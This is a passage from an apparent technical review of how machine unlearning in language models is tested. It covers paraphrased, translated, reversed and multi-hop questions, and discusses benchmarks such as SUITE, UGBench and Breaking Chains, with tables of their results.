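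### How the wording of the training data matters

The unlearning method only partly explains these differences. Wu and colleagues kept the facts and the methods the same and varied how a model had first learned the facts. Their main dataset has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. They used one or three wordings for unlearning and different wordings for testing.

They tried gradient ascent and a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. They ran each method at increasing strength and plotted how much retained knowledge was left against how much target knowledge was left. The area under this curve is 1 if only the target knowledge disappears, and 0.5 if both kinds disappear at the same rate. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

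| How the model learned the facts | Gradient ascent, 1 wording | Gradient ascent, 3 wordings | Task vector, 1 wording | Task vector, 3 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| One wording for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
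| Passages that mix several facts | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Passages with one sentence per fact | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them in several wordings and the surrounding facts in only one. But unlearning worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way, which makes them easier to target.

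The passages gave the worst results. When the model had learned several facts about a person from one paragraph and only one of them had to be unlearned, the methods erased the other facts about as fast as the target. Ordinary biographies and news articles mix facts in this way.

These findings suggest that benchmarks built on separate question-and-answer pairs, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look easier than it is for facts from ordinary text. Web pages state who wrote The Shining in many ways, usually alongside other facts about King. However, Wu and colleagues studied only facts that models learned through fine-tuning, and they leave open whether the same patterns hold for facts learned in the original training.

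The last four columns also show the effect of adding wordings to the forget set. Going from one wording to three improved the task-vector results by 0.02 to 0.07 on this model, while gradient ascent improved by at most 0.04 and sometimes got worse. On TOFU's fictitious authors, with Llama 2 7B, the extra wordings changed the score by at most 0.01.

### Other languages

A translated question is a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, an ACL paper, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgetting is consistent across languages. They invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each in English, and translated all 3,800 questions into nine other languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the facts in eight of the ten languages, then made it unlearn some of them in the same eight. They held out Afrikaans and Spanish to test what had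 spread to languages in which the model had not been trained on these facts.

Their first metric, the Knowledge Separability Score (KSS), starts with a forgetting score for each fact i:

S(i) = 1 − (share of languages in which the model answers i correctly).

The main version of KSS is the probability that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set has a higher S than a randomly chosen fact from the retain set, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

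The second metric, the Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS), looks for facts that seem forgotten in one language but survive in another. For languages a and b,

ps(a, b) = share of the forget-set facts failed in a that the model still answers in b.

KPS for language a is the average of ps(a, b) over the other languages b, and lower is better. The table gives the results for NPO, with KPS averaged over the eight training languages as the starting point.

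| Share of facts to forget | KSS, training languages | KSS, Afrikaans and Spanish | KPS, other training languages | KPS, Afrikaans and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Unlearning did well at separating the facts to forget from the facts to keep only when there were few to forget, and only in the languages used for unlearning. With 3% of the facts to forget, the model could still answer an average of 37% of the questions it had failed in one of these languages when asked in another. A person who tried all the other languages would recover at least that share.

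The starting language made a large difference. At 3%, KPS across the training languages was 0.17 for English and 0.44 for Tamil and Hebrew. Some of this may reflect language ability, since a model that is weak in Tamil can fail a Tamil question about a fact it knows in English. KPS for Afrikaans and Spanish may be lower because the model knew fewer of the facts in those languages before unlearning. Also computing KPS before unlearning would help separate these explanations from incomplete forgetting.

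Guessing is less of a concern here than in TOFU. In a pilot by Hwang and colleagues, a language model inventing profiles kept repeating certain values, such as Canadian nationality, which would let a model being tested guess correctly. So they drew the values from prepared lists instead.

### Other names and images

Hwang and colleagues left people's names untranslated, so a Russian question still contained the name in Latin letters, although a Russian speaker would normally write it in Cyrillic. Their results therefore do not show whether forgetting carries over to a different spelling of the name, which would be a kind of alias.

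A question can also identify an entity by a picture instead of its name. Liu and colleagues asked each question both ways. After a model unlearned the facts from text alone with NPO, accuracy fell by 35 points on questions with names but only 12 points on questions with pictures. Unlearning from text and images together carried over better, with drops of 37 points for pictures and 22 for names. After text-only unlearning, the relative drop in accuracy, averaged across all methods, was 21.2 points smaller for pictures than for names. In the opposite direction, from pictures to names, the difference was 12.2 points.

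### What more paraphrases would catch

More paraphrases in the test would show when a model has lost a fact only in the wording used for unlearning. Translations would do the same across languages, if the test includes some that were not used for unlearning. The test wordings also have to stay out of the forget set. Jia and colleagues liken unlearning on their test sentences to training on a validation set, since it makes evaluation harder without making the model forget more.

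Paraphrases would not reliably catch rare leaks. A model that names King in 1% of its replies to each of ten paraphrases would pass all ten under greedy decoding, so testers need to sample replies as well. Text paraphrases can't reveal whether a model still recognises a face. Only questions about other facts from the same passage will show whether unlearning has destroyed them.

Adding paraphrases also gives the model more chances to guess. Suppose a tester asks four multiple-choice paraphrases of a question, each with three options, and counts the fact as remembered if the model answers any of them correctly. A model that guesses independently each time would be counted as remembering 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%, of the facts. The fair comparison is with a reference model that answers the same four paraphrases and is scored by the same rule.

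Paraphrases of "Who is the author of The Shining?" all name the book and ask for the author, so they don't test whether the model can still name The Shining when asked what Stephen King wrote.

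## Reversed questions

"Who wrote The Shining?" and "What did Stephen King write?" rely on the same fact. A person who can answer one can often answer the other, but language models can often answer only one. Researchers found this while studying how models learn facts, and it suggests that a model that has unlearned a fact in one direction could still answer questions in the other.

### The reversal curse

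Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about them. The name always came before the description in one group of 30 facts and after it in another group of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

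| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the dataset when prompted with the description. Berglund and colleagues tried several model sizes, a much larger dataset, a question-and-answer format, and extra training on other facts written in both orders, but none of these helped.

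They also looked for the effect in facts GPT-4 had learned in its original training. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This result is less certain than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

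The effect disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a user writes "A is B" and then asks the reversed question, GPT-4 answers it easily. The model can therefore reverse a statement it has just read, but has trouble reversing one it has stored in its weights.

### Why the two directions come apart

Part of the explanation is in the training loss. A model that reads from left to right splits the probability of a sentence into steps:

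log p("King wrote The Shining") = log p(King) + log p(wrote | King) + log p(The Shining | King wrote).

Training on this sentence raises each term in the sum. The answer to "Who wrote The Shining?" depends on a different probability, p(King | The Shining, author), which is not in the sum. Training could still raise it indirectly, because the same weights produce the probabilities in both directions, but the fine-tuning experiments show that this usually doesn't happen.

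Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that models fail to reverse facts because they form one internal representation of an entity when reading its name and another when predicting it, and don't connect the two. To test this, they trained small models on artificial facts, giving some in both directions, so that a model could learn the general rule, and others in one direction only. When each entity was a single symbol with its own learned representation, ordinary models could reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (a score of 1 means the right answer always comes first). When each entity had a two-word name, like a person's, accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%.

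A redesigned model that predicts the representation of the next entity, instead of its name, did much better. It still got worse as more entities shared parts of their names. Wang and Sun explain this with the formula for one training step. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, α and β the neuron activations that produce them, L the loss and η the step size. Then a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b.

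The first term is the intended change for a. The second is interference from b, which is zero only if the two sets of activations do not overlap. Gradient-based unlearning methods change the weights in the same way, so an update aimed at one name can also disturb others.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, attribute reversal failures more to word order. They trained models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". In the best settings, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time, so they had learned how "father" and "son" relate. In both that question and the training sentence, A comes before B. When the question put B first, accuracy dropped substantially. Diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to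 right, did not have this problem.

The two explanations differ on how much left-to-right training is to blame, since Wang and Sun got ordinary left-to-right models to reverse facts once names were removed. For models trained on normal text, both imply that a fact learned in one order may be unavailable in the other.

Zhu and colleagues report that training on both orders reduces the problem, and other researchers have tried adding reversed or shuffled text. Wang and Sun argue that these fixes don't address the underlying problem, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. If they are right, a model can answer both questions about The Shining because it has read plenty of text in both orders and learned two separate associations.

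### From learning to unlearning

This is a reason to expect incomplete forgetting. Suppose a model has learned to name King when asked about The Shining and, separately, to name The Shining when asked about King. Gradient ascent on "Who is the author of The Shining?" can then raise the loss by weakening only the first association, because the loss does not include the probability of "The Shining" after a question about King.

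Research on model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, supports the same conclusion. Wang and Sun cite 2024 work by Ma and colleagues that found that editing a fact in one direction does not update it in the other.

But the second direction may not survive. The interference term in the formula above means an update can spread, and some unlearning methods damage a model's knowledge of a whole topic. A reversed answer may then disappear because the model has lost much more than the fact. Testing is the only way to find out which of these happens for a given method.

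The reversal curse also creates a trap for testers. A model that learned a fact in one order may have had no reverse access to lose. If a developer unlearned the name of Tom Cruise's mother from GPT-4 and then asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, a wrong answer would be no evidence of forgetting, since GPT-4 got that question wrong to begin with. A reversed query should count only if the model answered it before unlearning:

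reverse survival = (reversed queries answered both before and after) / (reversed queries answered before).

Suppose a model answers 33 of 100 reversed queries before unlearning and 30 of the same 33 afterwards. It can still answer 91% of the reversed queries it answered before, but a score of 30% would look like substantial forgetting if reported without the earlier score.

### SUITE

SUITE, a benchmark and training dataset by Peleg and colleagues, is the most detailed test of reversed questions so far. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has a direct question, a reverse question whose answer is the topic, and an indirect question that asks for the detail without naming the topic.

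Each question comes with ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so that a model could not pass by recognising one writer's style. The testers ask each version with and without a few unrelated questions and answers before it. A language model judges the replies, and a fact counts as known if any reply reveals it. This rule is strict because each fact has about 30 chances to be revealed for each kind of question. With 25 facts, each one accounts for 4 percentage points of the score.

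The retain questions range from other facts about the shuttle Challenger to distant subjects such as the International Space Station. Some, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a 100-metre race, have the same form as a forget question. Others, such as how deep the ocean trench Challenger Deep is, reuse a word from the topic. Peleg and colleagues score the retain questions by average accuracy, so the forget and retain percentages are not directly comparable.

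Peleg and colleagues compared unlearning with SUITE to unlearning with data in the style of LKF, an older set of lesser-known historical facts by Singh and colleagues. LKF's section on Challenger has 20 forget questions, 18 of which name Challenger and ask for a detail. None of the 20 is a reversed question. Peleg and colleagues built their LKF-style data from SUITE's 25 direct questions and some of its retain questions instead of using LKF's own questions, which keeps the facts the same in both conditions.

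The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed. The "direct or indirect" columns count a fact if either kind of question revealed it. PDU treats unlearning as optimisation under constraints. JensUn, also by Singh and colleagues, trains the model towards a short refusal, and JensUn++ is its successor.

| Method | LKF-style data: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | SUITE data: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
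|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answered all 25 reverse questions before unlearning, so each one is a fair test. After unlearning with NPO on direct questions only, it revealed 4 facts when asked directly but could still answer reverse questions about 23. Testing with direct questions alone would have missed most of the facts the model could still recall.

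### Why NPO and RMU fail differently

Models could still answer reverse questions after both NPO and RMU, but the results on indirect questions suggest different causes. Indirect questions leave out the word "Challenger", as reverse questions do, but ask for the same details as direct questions. After NPO, direct and indirect questions together revealed only 28% of the facts. The model had become less likely to produce details such as "73 seconds" even when the question did not name the shuttle. It had not been trained against answering "Challenger" and still gave that answer, as the argument about separate directions predicts.

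After RMU, direct and indirect questions together revealed 80%. The model failed when the prompt named Challenger and mostly succeeded when it didn't, regardless of the question's direction. Peleg and colleagues found a likely reason by asking ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which carmaker produces the Challenger (Dodge). The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten, but gave plausible answers again when they wrote "challenger" in lower case. RMU seems to have tied its scrambling to the capitalised word. Reversed questions got past it because the word was in the answer rather than the prompt, so their success does not require the model to have stored the fact twice.

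Stronger settings did not solve this for RMU. In the harshest run on SUITE's data, accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 58.0% to 23.5%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options, but the model still answered reverse questions for 19 of the 25 facts.

Three methods reduced the reverse score without training on any reverse questions. Gradient difference lowered it to 8%, but average accuracy on the retain questions fell from 51.1% to 23.8%, so the model probably lost the reversed answers as part of a general loss of knowledge. JensUn lowered the reverse score to 12% and kept retain accuracy at 45.7%, but its refusal also appeared in answers to unrelated questions, with fragments such as "NoNoNo" in 6 of the 10 harmless replies. JensUn++ did best, with a reverse score of 4% and retain accuracy of 47.1%. After all three methods, however, the model failed every test question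 about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster. Unlearning on direct questions can therefore lower the reverse score, but in these cases it also damaged answers the model should have kept.

### What training on reversed questions changes

About one in six of the forget examples in SUITE's training data are reverse questions. With this data, NPO's reverse score fell from 92% to 0%, while its direct score fell from 16% to 8%, a difference of two facts. The simplest explanation is that the answers NPO was trained to make less likely now included "Challenger".

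After this change, the reverse score no longer measures whether forgetting carries over from one direction to the other, because the reverse questions in the test are new only in wording. SUITE's other additions, such as the retain questions about the shuttle and the questions that copy the form of a forget question, may also have contributed to the improvement. Peleg and colleagues tested leaving out several kinds of retain question, but they never left out the reverse questions.

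The training also matched each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that the model had to respond to the content rather than the form. Without this matching, PDU's reverse score on Challenger rose from 24% to 60%, and NPO's from 0% to 12%.

**JensUn++** had the lowest scores with both datasets. Like JensUn, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions p and q:

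JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions. JS is never larger than log 2, so the loss cannot grow without bound as it does in gradient ascent. JensUn++ keeps the model's predictions on retain questions close to the original ones and moves its predictions on forget questions towards a full-sentence refusal, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

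In half of the forget examples, the refusal starts immediately. The rest give the model part of the correct answer, usually only the first few tokens, and then train it to refuse from there. Without these partial answers, the model learned little more than to open with a refusal. It still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts under at least one kind of question, although its training loss had fallen below one millionth. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training so that its gradient matches the size of the retain gradient.

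Replies are also easier to read after unlearning with JensUn++ than with JensUn. When Llama unlearned the four topics one after another, 77% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish with JensUn, and none were with JensUn++. SUITE counts gibberish as forgetting, so the forget score alone would not show this difference.

### Other topics and other models

Peleg and colleagues chose each method's settings using its results on the Challenger topic, so the Challenger scores probably overstate somewhat how well the methods work. The other three topics are a better test. This table gives the reverse scores for Llama 3.2 3B after training on SUITE. The first number in each cell is for unlearning the four topics in sequence, and the second is for unlearning them together.

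| Topic | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | PDU | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger disaster | 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 28 | 16 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Salem witch trials | 96 | 72 / 92 | 80 / 92 | 60 / 92 | 16 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Steve Jobs's medical history | 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 32 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Britney Spears's conservatorship | 92 | 44 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

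Salem stands out because the model still answered between 60% and 92% of its reverse questions after gradient difference, NPO or PDU, even though it had trained on reverse questions. After sequential NPO, direct and indirect questions together revealed only 12% of the Salem facts, while reverse questions revealed 80%. Adding reversed questions to the forget set is therefore not a reliable fix for these methods.

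Peleg and colleagues do not explain the exception. The retain data may have counteracted the forget data. It included questions about other places called Salem, a 1914 fire in Salem, Massachusetts, and European witch hunts. These questions may have kept the words of the forbidden answer in use.

The next table shows scores averaged over all four topics for three models that unlearned the topics together. The first number is the direct score and the second is the reverse score. Here each fact is worth one point.

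| Model | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | PDU | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71 / 91 | 8 / 23 | 2 / 26 | 17 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 54 / 85 | 2 / 29 | 20 / 45 | 1 / 59 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 58 / 82 | 17 / 47 | 9 / 37 | 2 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

For gradient difference, NPO and PDU, the reverse score is higher than the direct score on every model. The gap is largest for PDU on Ministral, where the model revealed 1% of the facts when asked directly and 59% when asked in reverse. But the averages can hide how uneven the effect is. On Llama, all 23 of the reverse answers that survived gradient difference came from Salem, as did 23 of the 26 that survived NPO.

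The gap also depends on how aggressively a method unlearns. When Qwen unlearned the topics in sequence, the reverse score was 0% with NPO and 1% with PDU. Average accuracy on the retain questions fell from 52.0% to about 30% with both methods, so the model lost much of its other knowledge along with the reversed answers.

Reversed questions revealed more facts than adversarially rewritten ones. Peleg and colleagues also rewrote each direct question in ten adversarial ways, including French and Spanish translations, scrambled word order and role-play. On Ministral after unlearning with PDU, these rewrites revealed 3% of the facts, while reversed questions revealed 59%. Before unlearning, the rates were 49% and 85%, a difference too small to explain the gap.

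### How easy the reversed answers are to guess

The answer to all 25 reverse questions on a topic is the topic itself. For example, one asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and another asks which shuttle's final flight had Barbara Morgan as the backup to Christa McAuliffe. The answer to both is Challenger. NASA has lost only two shuttles in flight, Challenger and Columbia, so a model that retains none of the details could still get many of these questions right, especially with about 30 chances.

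The scores before unlearning support this suspicion. Llama's answers revealed 71% of the facts when it was asked directly but 91% when it was asked in reverse. So for at least 20 of the 100 facts, it could name the topic from a detail that it could not state. The difference for Ministral was 31 points. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern with celebrities' parents, where the reversed question was much harder. A parent's name is an obscure clue to the celebrity, unlike a question about a shuttle that broke apart, which gives most of the answer away.

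Because the questions share an answer, the 25 results are also not independent. A model that readily produces "Challenger" will pass nearly all of them, and one whose training has suppressed the word will fail nearly all. JensUn's reverse score on Challenger fell from 96% to 0% when Peleg and colleagues doubled its learning rate, the size of each training step. NPO's drop from 92% to 0% may likewise reflect one change in the model's behaviour more than the loss of 23 separate facts.

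SUITE covers real events, so there is no reference model for estimating how much of a score comes from guessing. Without one, a high score on reversed questions is good evidence that the model still connects the topic with its details, but weak evidence that it retains any particular detail.

A reverse question is a direct test when someone wants a model to stop associating them with a medical condition or a court case. They would object if a description of the case still led the model to name them, and a lucky guess would do them the same harm. If the aim is instead to remove a single fact, such as the identity of the backup astronaut, a reverse question with "Challenger" as its answer is a poor test, and the direct and indirect questions are more informative.

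### UGBench

Wang and colleagues also included reversed questions in their benchmark, UGBench, which tests 13 existing unlearning methods. Its rephrased questions cover TOFU's invented authors and the Harry Potter books. For reversed questions and the other kinds of query, it uses ZsRE, a dataset of questions about real entities that researchers often use to test model editing.

The table shows the ZsRE results for Phi, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The scores are ROUGE-L recall out of 100, and lower scores mean more forgetting. One-hop questions use the forgotten answer as a step towards another fact.

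| Kind of query | Questions in the forget set | Reference model | Range for 13 existing methods | PerMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 96 | 50.4 | 81.8–96.8 | 74.0 |
| Aliased subject | 73 | 50.4 | 64.8–97.2 | 86.5 |
| One-hop | 259 | 49.1 | 81.7–99.4 | 85.6 |

PerMU is Wang and colleagues' own method. It adds noise to the words the model is most sensitive to, usually the subject's name, and records the model's predictions with the subject obscured. It then trains the model towards those predictions, after subtracting a small share of the original ones. PerMU did better than the existing methods on reversed questions, but its score was still well above the reference model's.

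The ZsRE results for Phi give no score for the original questions, so they don't show whether the reversed facts survived because of the reversal. The 13 methods appear to have had little effect on answers to the reversed questions, but if a method also left the original questions at 85, its reversed score of 85 would mean that the model had forgotten very little in either direction.

The other datasets suggest that forgetting may have been weak. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept a similar level of general ability, which limited how much the models forgot. On the Harry Potter questions, Llama 2 7B scored at least 87 on the original questions after every existing method, compared with 44 for the reference model. On TOFU with 5% of the questions to forget, gradient ascent left a score of 73 on the original questions and 46 on the rephrased ones, compared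 with 40 and 36 for the reference model. In these results the model recalled the original wording better than the new one, the opposite of what we would expect if, as Wang and colleagues conclude, existing methods make a model forget only the exact wording used for unlearning.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi on ZsRE before unlearning, but do not specify whether this included the reversed questions. It probably did, because the unlearned models scored over 80 on reversed questions, while the reference model scored 50 from what it already knew and from the retain set. The difference has to come from training on the facts to be forgotten, and experiments by Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on questions in the original direction alone would not have produced it. If the reversed questions were included, Phi had an ability to answer them that unlearning could remove, but it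 had that ability because it was trained in both directions.

The reference scores for reversed and aliased questions are identical to two decimal places on every measure, including the probability of the answer and the model's general ability. Different sets of 96 and 73 questions are very unlikely to give the same results, so at least one set of scores may come from other questions.

One of UGBench's ZsRE experiments reports scores on one-hop questions alongside scores on the original questions, but it doesn't do this for reversed ones. After NPO with a retain loss, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.5 on the original questions, 58.9 on rephrased ones and 74.2 on one-hop ones, so forgetting carried over almost fully to new wordings and much less to questions that needed another step. UGBench lacks this comparison for reversed questions, but GONE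 reports it. NPO scored 0.635 on GONE's direct queries and 0.209 on its inverse ones, where higher means more forgotten.

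## Questions that chain several facts

Researchers first used chained questions, such as "Where was the author of The Shining born?", to test model editing. *MQuAKE* (2023) gives the example of editing a model so that it names Rishi Sunak as the UK prime minister. The model should then also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, since a model that has lost one of the facts in a chain should no longer be able to answer the full question.

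### The first tests

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier work that tested unlearning with questions that chain several facts. In *Breaking Chains*, they had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn 523 (5%) of the original, unedited facts in MQuAKE. They then asked it questions that chained two to four facts, usually including one unlearned fact. For example, a model that has unlearned who runs Tesla might be asked, "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?"

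Gradient ascent and NPO severely damaged the model after one pass through the data, so Choi and colleagues added a retain loss. They scored the model's written replies by ROUGE-L recall and also used a ranking score, the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain loss.

| Score | Forgotten facts, direct | Forgotten facts, chained | Retained facts, direct | Retained facts, chained |
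|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, before | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Ranking, after | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| ROUGE-L, before | 58.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| ROUGE-L, after | 51.2 | 29.1 | 74.0 | 34.5 |

The ranking score fell by 32 points on direct questions and by only 8 on chained ones. Choi and colleagues say the answer could still be extracted with 90% of the chained questions. That overstates what a user would see. Even before unlearning, the model's written replies to chained questions scored only 29 on ROUGE-L, so it often failed to state answers it ranked first.

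The written replies still support the main finding. Scores on retained facts rose during unlearning, probably because the retain loss also taught the model the expected answer format, so the fair measure of forgetting is the gap between retained and forgotten facts. That gap grew by 21 points on direct questions and by about 7 on chained questions, so forgetting carried over to the chained questions only about a third as strongly.

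The gap between direct and chained questions was larger for Phi-3.5 Mini, a smaller model. After unlearning with the same method, its ranking score on forgotten facts fell from 89.1 to 36.6 for direct questions but rose from 81.4 to 88.5 for chained ones. Enlarging the forget set lowered Llama's scores on chained questions about forgotten facts, but its scores on chains of retained facts fell almost as far, which suggests general damage to the model.

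Choi and colleagues also proposed a fix called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits a chained question into simple ones, and a copy of the model from before unlearning answers each of them. The system refuses to reply if any of these answers is too improbable under the unlearned model. MUNCH lowered the ranking score for forgotten chains from 90.0 to 7.4 and the score for retained chains from 95.4 to 86.2. It only suppresses the knowledge, because the operator has to keep the original model, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights. They doubt that training could safely remove it, because every fact connects to others if the chain is long enough, and nobody has settled how many hops the forgetting should cover.

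Most later benchmarks, including FaithUn, UGBench and Peleg and colleagues' SUITE, contain chained questions. Dahal and colleagues had a model write two- and three-hop questions, with instructions to make the forgotten object the exact answer and leave it out of the question. In October 2026, *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* extended the idea to AI assistants that store facts about a user and are asked to forget one.

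### Building the questions from the model's own knowledge

A fixed set of chained questions may ask about facts that a given model never knew. Shah and colleagues avoid this with a four-step procedure that builds the questions from the answers the model gives before unlearning.

1. They ask the model about a chosen person, for example "Who is Stephen King?", and a language model converts the replies into triples.
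2. They ask about each new entity in those triples, such as The Shining, and then about the entities that turn up in the new replies. Each round covers fewer entities than the last.
3. The model rates how relevant each triple is to the person, which separates facts that should go from facts that should stay. It also identifies aliases, such as Stephen Edwin King.
4. They turn paths through the resulting graph into one-, two- and three-hop questions, and sample 100 of each kind.

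If the first round gives b₀ entities and each later round gives α times as many as the one before, the total after d rounds is

N = b₀ · (1 − α^d) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8, the average graph for a person in RWKU had about 58 entities after one round, 104 after two and 141 after three. Building a graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model. The graphs covered 78% of the facts in RWKU's own questions. The approach works less well for obscure subjects such as those in WMDP, because the model's answers about them are inconsistent. It also has no outside check, so an answer counts as "correct" if it matches the model's earlier output.

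Shah and colleagues then tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. This table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after unlearning with some of them. In the first three columns of scores, a lower number means more forgetting. The last column covers facts the model should keep that are one step away from the forgotten ones, such as who the protagonist of The Shining is.

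| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| In-context instruction | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO with retain loss | 16.3 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 65.3 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
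| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the main model's. It had the best balance of forgetting and retention, but its accuracy still rose with each added hop, as it did for all 12 methods. Average accuracy was similar on Phi-4-mini (23.1%, 30.3% and 37.3%) and on IBM's Granite 3.2 8B (19.8%, 27.2% and 32.7%).

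Most of the forgetting carried over to the two-hop questions. Accuracy fell by 78.5 points on one-hop questions and by 70.2 on two-hop ones, a much smaller difference than Choi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that most of Shah and colleagues' examples end at the forgotten person's name, which unlearning makes the model less likely to produce in general. A chain that only passes through the name can end in an answer that unlearning never targeted. Shah and colleagues' three-hop examples include both types. One asks for the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, and another asks who that author is married to. If the three-hop set mixes the two types, some of its higher score may come from chains that only pass through the name.

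The study has other weaknesses. Shah and colleagues say that they kept only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning, so every score before unlearning should be 100%, but the three-hop score is 84.1%. Either the filter was incomplete or the model's answers changed between the two rounds. Each result is also an average of only three runs, and each run unlearned 1% of the targets, or two of RWKU's 200 people, so the scores depend on very few people.

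In an extra experiment on the Harry Potter books from MUSE, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on MUSE's measure of retained knowledge, a sign that the model was broken. But in Shah and colleagues' own test, a model unlearned the same way answered 66% of the questions about neighbouring facts. These scores are hard to reconcile, because a broken model should not be able to answer those questions.

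### Aliases and step-by-step answers

In one of two variations on the two-hop questions, Shah and colleagues replaced the entity in the middle of the chain with an alias. Average accuracy after unlearning rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, with the largest change for task vectors, from 44.5% to 49.7%. The aliases made almost no difference before unlearning (97.2% against 97.4%), so the increase does not come from easier questions.

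In the other variation, examples in the prompt showed the model how to solve the question in steps. The average stayed at 26.9%, which is surprising. A model that writes "The book is The Shining" and then looks for the author is answering the direct question it was trained to fail. If that training worked reliably, accuracy should have dropped towards the one-hop score of 20.1%.

### Why a two-hop question might escape

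Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's hidden states. They used PatchScopes, a technique that copies a hidden state from one prompt into another and has the model describe it. The second prompt listed repetitions such as "cat is cat, table is table", followed by the copied state and "is", which leads the model to name what the state represents.

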